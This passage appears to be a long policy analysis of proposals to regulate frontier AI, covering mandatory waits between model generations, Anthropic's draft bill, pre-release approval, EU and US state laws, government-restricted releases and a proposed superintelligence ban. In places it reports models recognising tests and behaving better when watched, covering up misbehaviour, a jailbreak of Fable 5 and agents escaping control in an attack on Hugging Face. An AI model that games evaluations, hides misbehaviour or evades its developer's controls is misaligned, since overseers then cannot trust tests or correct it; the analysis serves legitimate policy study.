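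This property is useful for slowing recursive self-improvement, because the wait has the most effect when each model improves greatly on the last. Suppose that a few generations later, the newest model could build its successor in 30 days, and the model before it worked at a fifth of that speed. A 90-day wait would then lengthen the cycle from 30 days to 102, while a 14-day wait would lengthen it to only about 41.

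The formula holds only if the older model can't finish the successor during the wait. If the older model worked at half speed in the 30-day case, it would finish in 60 days, and the company would have its successor without using the newest model. The formula also assumes that the newest model would speed up every part of the work equally. But a company could lose less time by using the wait for tasks that the newest model would speed up least, such as letting a long training run finish.

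Companies could also arrange their releases to reduce the effect of the wait. Anthropic's prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker. A company with such a schedule might often have a fairly recent model whose wait had already ended. It might also improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities". Ten successive improvements of 5 per cent compound to more than 60 per cent. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait, instead of with the one before it.

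Häggström used a simpler calculation to criticise Anthropic's 14-day wait. He supposed that the company could no longer stop AI after six more generations of Claude, so six waits would gain 84 days. He assumed no progress during each wait, which he recognised as generous to Anthropic. If the older model worked at 0.8 of the new one's speed, the six waits would gain only about 17 days. Six 90-day waits would gain 540 days if the older model were no help, and 108 if it worked at 0.8 of the new one's speed.

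A wait may be worthwhile even if it delays little, because it gives people time to study a new model before the model helps build another. Fourteen days is short for that purpose too. METR took about eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so a similar study would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

### Safety work during the wait

Both the proposed law and Anthropic's trial let a company use the new model for safety work while it waits. Anthropic's staff can start this work as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A strict ban on using the model during the wait would be self-defeating in some cases. If Heron can find holes in its developer's security, the developer should want to find them before training a model that would be more valuable to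 thieves.

UA.News describes the exceptions in Amodei's proposed law as narrow, but much research serves both safety and capabilities. If Heron repairs a scoring program that had been rewarding faked results, the next model will be more honest and will also learn more from its training, because faking no longer earns points. Security work can also serve both purposes. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude has sped up the programming. In-house tools give attackers fewer ways in, but they could also make researchers faster.

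Anthropic's trial excludes research "aimed at" improving future capabilities. This wording makes the exception harder to check, because an outsider can see what Heron did more easily than why someone asked for it. A law could instead list the permitted tasks and the teams allowed to do them. The company would then give only those teams access to Heron and record every request. Embedded evaluators could read a random sample of the records and question staff about the doubtful ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei writing in September that evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

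Such records would still miss some evasions. During the wait, a safety team could have Heron produce many worked solutions, for instance to test a monitoring system, and another team could train the successor on them months later. To prevent this, the law would have to cover Heron's output as well as Heron itself.

The rule would also have to define when the waiting period starts. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but engineers can run partly trained versions of a model before then. If the rule didn't cover those versions, a company could use one for capabilities research during training and still comply by waiting afterward.

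### The draft bill of October

Six weeks before the essay, Politico published details of a much weaker proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

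The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use on its own.

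Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Baker Botts observed that no disclosed incident had caused deaths or damage on the scale the draft required. That comparison is a little unfair, because the draft concerned future risk, not past damage. The draft's requirement that a risk be imminent is a bigger problem. If a training run will produce a dangerous model in four months, a judge could well find that it poses no imminent danger and let the run continue. Amodei's November principles would let a regulator stop that run.

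The October draft and the essay also conflict over state law. The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*, Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Few of the draft's critics thought the draft was strong.

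Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded on 18 October. He admitted that the wording on state law was not precise enough and promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). He also said the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and propose ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluators. The draft had let developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the pay did not depend on the results.

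Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that offering a weak one as a starting point suggested Anthropic would accept a weak result.

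Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, was milder at first. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that summer. Bullock also saw a respectable reason to limit the government's power to shut models down, since a president who disliked a company could abuse it. Anthropic had reason to fear this. According to Yeni Şafak, the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

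Bullock judged Anthropic more harshly after the November essay. He agreed with many of its proposals, but wrote that the company had supported "exactly one federal bill" and that this bill included none of them. Common Dreams reports that he concluded the company wanted to race to RSI with as little democratic oversight as possible. He proposed that someone write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supported the bill.

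Amodei comes closest to replying in the essay, where he promises to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock's conclusion about motive goes further than the evidence, because the draft would look much the same whether Anthropic had weakened it out of fear of the White House or dislike of all oversight. But the November proposals would give the government broad blocking powers while the same president is in office. If Anthropic now accepts that danger, fear of the White House is no longer a reason for it to ask Congress for less than Amodei does, and it could publish a revised bill.

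### Whether the rules would slow AI enough, and for whom

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thought Amodei's proposed waits were too short. He warned that companies could still get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in the proposals would keep progress from "dramatically accelerating". The illustration supports him if successive models are similar, since a 15 per cent longer cycle would do little to offset the near doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic. But "nothing" is too strong, because Amodei's proposal allows, but does not require, an agency to extend the wait to a year or block a model under the pacing rule, and either could slow progress a great deal.

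Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, objected to judging models case by case. They argued that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so an approval system could produce "a sort of safety-washing", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before but with official approval. The year's evidence gives their argument some support, since some models recognise when they are being tested and others have begun to cover up misbehaviour.

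Westover and Sheffield's objection applies most to the powers to block a model based on tests, and less to the waiting period, which would cover every significantly more capable model whether or not anyone had found it dangerous. The agency would still have to measure capability, but that is usually easier than predicting how a model will behave once it is powerful and unsupervised. For people who accept their view, a longer automatic wait would be the most useful of Amodei's five ideas. Rep. Greg Casar and others would go further and ban the most powerful systems.

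Other critics suspected that Anthropic wanted to hold back its rivals. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one commentator accused Anthropic of asking for a speed limit so that competitors would have to wait for it. The company with the best model for research would lose the most time from a wait, because its older model is the poorest substitute for the new one. The rule would therefore help Anthropic against Google only if Google had the better research model. Outsiders cannot easily tell which company is ahead, since the companies keep their best models private for a time.

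Chinese companies would not have to wait. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two cycles with a 90-day wait each would use up a six-month lead if the older model were no help, but only 36 days of it if the older model worked at 0.8 of the new model's speed. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips and by cutting off China's remote access to data centres. He thinks this would give American companies more room to be careful. These measures would not slow what China can do with the chips it already has.

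Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, repeated the charge that such rules would let established companies with "armies of lawyers" shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposals partly address this by applying only to frontier companies. The framework Anthropic published in June would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, which would exempt almost every start-up. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that the October draft set a lower threshold for frontier models and could affect much of Silicon Valley.

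The economist Alex Tabarrok doubted that this was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. He argued that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are discussing AI rules in public and are mostly wary of the industry. The October draft weakens his argument, because Anthropic circulated it privately until Politico obtained a copy.

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government could use its power to block training, or the threat of doing so, against a company it disliked. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a clear procedure. The October draft went further and required a court order, but a judge might take weeks to rule on a run that is already dangerous. A law could let the agency pause a run immediately for a few days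 and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

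## Approval before commercial release

A law could require a company to prove a frontier model safe before selling it, without restricting training, testing or internal use. Amodei's November proposals would also let regulators block training, but in June 2026 he asked only for power over release. An October 2026 column in the Observer argues for letting chip makers, data centres and AI laboratories carry on as they are, with stronger checks before new models reach the market.

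Requiring approval at release has practical advantages. The regulator can test a finished model, whereas blocking a training run means forecasting what the run will produce. A company cannot sell a product in secret, so enforcement doesn't require inspectors in data centres. Because the company wants to sell the model, it has a reason to produce evidence and answer questions quickly. While it waits for approval, its older products stay on the market and its researchers can improve the safeguards.

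### Drugs and aircraft

The Observer column compares AI models to medicines. Laboratories constantly develop new compounds, some of them dangerous, but these must pass a system of safety tests before they reach pharmacies.

The comparison with drugs supports requiring approval before release better than it supports leaving development unregulated. Before an American company gives a new drug to its first human volunteer, it must file its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. The FDA gets involved as soon as an experiment could hurt someone, years before any sale. Training or testing an AI model that has tools can also put people at risk.

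Drug approval is also slow, usually taking seven to eight years at the FDA or its European counterpart, according to Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a regulator that took even one year would mostly approve obsolete products. To keep up, it would have to decide with much less evidence than the FDA gets.

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design meets the FAA's standards before airlines can fly it, and the agency can ground the design later, as it did with the Boeing 737 Max in 2019. The FAA had let Boeing's own staff do much of that aircraft's certification, so approval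 is a weak protection when the regulator relies on the company it regulates.

Aviation also has standards that AI lacks. Engineers know what load a wing must carry, and can test one by bending it until it breaks. Nobody has an agreed figure for how reliably a model must stay within its instructions, or a test to show that it does. Amodei also limits the comparison, because he thinks the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, be less like aircraft than like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules.

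### What Anthropic proposed in June

Amodei's essay proposes compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Either a government agency or private bodies authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's deployment. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

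OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier that did not let the evaluator block deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this difference as central.

The details in the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which accompanied the essay, are more tentative. An outside evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. A government agency could act if a company failed to complete the required reports, chose an unqualified or compromised evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found that models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. Possible remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the violation and, in extreme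 cases, restrictions on models already in use.

This falls short of approval before release, because the framework doesn't make the company wait for the evaluator's review. It requires a summary of test results when a model goes on general sale and a risk report at least every six months. If Heron turned out to be dangerous, it could be on sale for months before the evaluator reported, and the prohibition would then mainly delay its successor. Legislators could close this gap by requiring the evaluator's report before release.

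One safeguard in the framework would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary officials but make the evaluator's judgement decisive. Anthropic therefore suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones, particularly when the stakes are high.

It is also unclear whether the agency could stop employees from using a model. Risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, and the framework sometimes calls internal use "deployment". But the remedies refer only to deployment in general, and the essay describes blocking a "release".

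### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act begin with "placing on the market", which means making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a company's free chatbot counts.

The Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development on any model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. This second exclusion does not cover planned tests in real-world conditions, but an agent's escape from a sandbox would probably not count as a planned test.

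Internal use is harder to classify. The Act's preamble suggests that the rules don't cover a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If engineers use Heron only to build its successor, the company could argue that Heron is not essential to anything it sells today, though a regulator might answer that the successor is a product.

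For the largest general-purpose models, some duties start earlier. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and it can know this before training ends. It must also assess and reduce serious risks from the model's development, as well as its sale and use.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply that appeared in July 2025, gives these duties more content. A company that signs it agrees to:

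- confirm a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission;
- run lighter evaluations during development, at points it has set in advance, such as a given amount of computation;
- continue with development, sale or use only if it judges the risks acceptable;
- complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

The third commitment is close to a promise to pause, but the company judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable. European officials do not approve models in advance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers would probably not apply to a research model that its developer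 never put on the European market, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to a company as soon as it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to an archived copy of the law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the company also has yearly revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework. The company must also publish a report on the model before or when it deploys the model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this public reporting with the EU's rules, under which companies report to regulators.

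The definition of deployment exempts access that a company gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Outside testers need such an exemption, but a company could also describe an early sale to selected partners as an evaluation and publish nothing yet.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see the summaries. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed internal assessments from the public disclosure rules in the same round of amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

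SB 53 does not let any Californian regulator stop a release. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own safety framework. For the smallest developer covered by these penalties, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. So an attack like the one on Hugging Face would most likely qualify only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

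New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Polk explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, which has no such prohibition.

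The amended act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California's law, it addresses internal use. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general will enforce the act through penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. As in California, no official will be able to stop a release.

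Amodei groups Illinois' SB 315, which Anthropic helped to pass in early 2026, with these two as transparency legislation. He says such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents, and that a power to block releases would be the next step. He does not make clear whether SB 315 covers internal use. CSIS, a Washington think tank, analyzed laws and bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

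### The federal executive order

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs officials to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

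An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The law firm points out that the public usually gets a model after the trusted partners do, so the delay before general release could exceed 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory.

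The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from turning the voluntary scheme into a licence, but Congress could still create one, and the government could still use its existing powers under other laws. The order's tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify as "covered" on that ground.

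### Three restricted releases

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those other laws. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm on 12 June it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

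The controls were prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was unremarkable because several weaker models could find the same flaws. With the government's help, the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and most customers regained access the next day.

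Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it had a good point about the standard. It believed every company's safeguards had similar weaknesses, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The directive also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, so export law restricted internal use as well as release. Under most laws written for AI, governments can only ask companies to report on internal use.

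Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, and that it had never made such a request before. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this kind of process permanent, saying it keeps the best tools from customers and from people who defend computer networks.

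Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. However, OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had forced a rival to withdraw two models, so refusing would have carried an obvious risk. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a wider launch in early July after technical tests and talks with OpenAI. OpenAI planned that launch for 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

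OpenAI itself imposed the limits on GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the company would release the model but keep its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them later to more people doing defensive work. It also made Astra refuse more kinds of cyber requests from accounts the company considered higher risk. Customers lose much less when a company restricts some functions than when it withholds the whole model, but the restrictions work only if the filters can separate defensive requests from attacks.

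### Dangers that arise before release

Officials tested GPT-5.6 shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, but approval for sale would never have covered the internal model mainly responsible.

The same limitation applies to half of Anthropic's June list. Biological and cyber misuse mostly require someone to get access to the model as a customer or steal it. Loss of control and automated research can happen entirely inside the company, and the research may be well advanced by the time anyone applies for approval. OpenAI similarly distinguishes malicious people using Astra from the model acting without authorisation, and says the second danger exists during development as well as after release.

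An approval rule might even increase the internal danger. A company with an unapproved model could use the chips it had set aside for customers to run more copies of the model on research into the next one.

### Models that recognise a test

Approval depends on tests, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model would do something seriously unauthorised in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. If it never recognised a test, evaluators would need about 3,000 test tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. They would need about 6,000 if it recognised half of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, and about 300,000 if it recognised 99 per cent.

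Astra reportedly recognised tests around half the time. Evaluators could compensate for a similar rate in Heron by running twice as many tests, but only if Heron recognised tests at random. The most informative tests present the model with an unusual temptation, such as an unguarded password, and these may also be the easiest to recognise. If Heron recognised all of them, evaluators would learn nothing from running more of the same kind.

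The evidence is weakened more for some risks than for others. If Heron breaks into a well-defended system during a test, the regulator can be confident that it has that ability, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. A failure proves less, because Heron might have held back. Tests of whether separate filters block a known kind of request remain fairly reliable, because those filters do not depend on Heron's behaviour. The evidence is weakest on whether Heron will stay within its limits when it is not being monitored. A regulator could therefore approve Heron's defences against criminal misuse with some confidence while knowing much less about the risk of losing control of the model.

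Real use would give better evidence because the tasks would be genuine. A regulator could ask for records of Heron's work inside the company, or allow a limited release and study what happened. Either way, people would be using Heron before the regulator had decided whether it was safe.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the weights were on servers it controlled or could cut off. Once a company has published a model's weights, no order can recall them, so a decision about an open model can only work if it is made before release.

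Tests for open models would also have to be stricter, because someone who runs a model on their own machines can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. An evaluator should judge an open model by what it can do without safeguards, after a capable person has tried to remove its refusals. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, users could run it without the filters and get something much closer to Mythos 5.

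By this standard, a regulator might never approve open release of the most capable models. That would hurt researchers who study models by changing them, and businesses that cannot send their data to someone else's servers. An American approval law would also not bind developers abroad. Anthropic found that models including Kimi K2.7, which is Chinese, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. The law could punish American companies for hosting a foreign model, but it could not stop people elsewhere from sharing the weights.

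### Why release still matters

Still, release is when the danger from crime and terrorism grows most, and approval would come just before it. A company has thousands of employees and knows who they are, whereas Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one person in a million wanted to use a model to attack a hospital's computers, a company with 5,000 employees would probably employ none of them, while a product with 200 million users would have about 200. Each of them could try repeatedly and share whatever worked.

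Delay does harm on the same scale, because the 200 million also include people who would use the model to find and repair the flaws that criminals exploit. Giving defenders a few weeks' head start, as the trusted-partner programmes do, is reasonable when they can repair the software in that time. It helps less against biological weapons, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch. A regulator could therefore approve Heron for general use but reserve its hacking abilities for vetted defenders at first, and withhold its help with dangerous biology from almost everyone.

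## Banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development by law

An approval law lets a company finish building Heron before anyone decides whether it is safe enough to sell. Some people want the law to stop companies from training such a model at all. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, spread this idea through two open letters. The idea reached Congress in September 2026 as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

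### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The first letter appeared in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists backed it, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, quoted the letter three years later in his bill against building new data centres, *AI Data Center Moratorium*. In the quoted passage, the signatories also ask that the pause be "public and verifiable" and that governments impose one if the companies don't act quickly.

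A pause on these terms would have delayed the next generation of models and changed little else. OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4 and using it internally. Its rivals could have trained models up to GPT-4's level, and everyone could have spent the six months buying chips for the next training run. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful", so companies would also have had to agree on one. No leading company paused. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might have had little effect on the company.

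The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. In a poll published with the statement, about two in three American adults thought superintelligence should not be created, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

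The "prohibition" in the statement is effectively a very long pause, since it would end once both conditions held. It would probably not have stopped any of the models that caused the incidents of 2026, because a company training any of them could plausibly have claimed that the model would not outperform everyone at nearly everything. Developers also learn much of what a model can do only after training it, so they could build a superintelligence without expecting to.

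Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, objected that the statement lacked details on how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of an open letter, but a criminal law must specify the details from the start.

### What the Act would forbid

Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Companies would need federal permission to resume advanced work after the pause.

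The ban would cover building, releasing, owning or funding a superintelligence, according to HK01's Hong Kong report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. It would also apply to systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". HK01's examples are evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions.

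The pause would generally cover any system whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

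The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. That could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security, created in November 2002, took in most of its agencies the following March, but those agencies already had staff. An AI department would have to recruit specialists who can earn far more at AI companies. Government departments also nearly always have vacancies, so a court might have to decide what "fully staffed" means.

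The president would appoint the head of the department. A president who disliked the law would have little reason to leave the post empty, because that would prolong the pause and keep the companies' work frozen. Such a president would do better to staff the department quickly with people who wanted weak rules. The pause would then end early, and officials who did not believe in the ban on superintelligence would be responsible for it.

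### Products, repairs and research during the pause

Companies could keep selling products they had already released. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. However, the rule against modification could stop companies from updating those products. Developers continually retrain chatbots, adjust their instructions and connect them to new tools. If all these changes count as modification, a company would break the law by giving Heron access to a calendar.

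*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their plan, mentions no exemption for safety research, security fixes or testing. Neither does The Standard's description of the pause. Without an exemption, whether the pause covered such work would depend largely on the meaning of "modify".

In June, for example, Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 by training a separate filter to block requests that got around the model's safeguards. If "system" means the model alone, Anthropic could do this during the pause, provided the filter took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The repair would be illegal if "system" means the whole product. Retraining the model to refuse such requests would be illegal on either reading.

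Safety researchers could still read a model's transcripts, study its internal workings and run most tests, because none of this changes the model. They could not retrain a covered model to see whether it stops cheating, and would have to use smaller models, which may not misbehave in the same ways. The pause would also stop evaluators from fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, which they sometimes do to learn how dangerous it would be without them.

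Because testing could largely continue, accidents during tests could still happen. If the pause had begun on 1 July 2026, OpenAI would have had to stop its reinforcement learning runs, but it could still have run the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face later that month. Its staff could have kept using an unreleased model only if "deploy" does not include internal use. Even then, they could not have trained a successor above the threshold, so recursive self-improvement would have been limited to designs and experiments on smaller models.

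The permanent ban also gives developers a reason not to test their models. If Heron's developer tests whether the model can evade a shutdown command and finds that it can, the company has good evidence that it owns a prohibited system. A developer that never ran the test would know less and might find it easier to deny having been reckless. Congress could remove this incentive by protecting companies that report such a finding within a few days and isolate the model.

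Legislators could also narrow the rule on modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines for the AI Act, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A much lower limit would let an American company patch its products during a pause but prevent it from training a new model and calling it "fine-tuning".

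### Licences and penalties

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get final approval before deploying it publicly. The department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect one from the internet, change it or disable it. It would have powers both before training and after release, unlike the officials who enforce California's and New York's laws.

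Casar and Sanders modelled the prison sentence of up to 20 years on existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, it would apply to company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions. HK01 reports that employees who do not make decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry.

A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. California's fines are small enough for a large company to ignore, but a government may hesitate to dissolve a company whose products hundreds of millions of people use. Large fines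 that grow with each day of violation would be easier to impose than dissolution.

### Whether a current model is already a superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The summary of 3 September defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone can easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

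A prosecutor could make a serious case against a current model under the September 3 wording. Frontier models write, translate, program and answer legal and medical questions at least as well as many people, which could easily count as "a broad range" of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the newly released Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Roll Call describes artificial general intelligence as AI that could equal human reasoning. A prosecutor could quote Brockman's statement, although he had a commercial reason to praise Astra.

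The phrase "easily be modified" would broaden the definition further. Astra's safeguards do not remove its abilities, and a small change to a model's scaffolding can turn a chatbot into an agent that works for hours. A developer would have to consider what a competent engineer could turn Heron into, as well as what it does when released.

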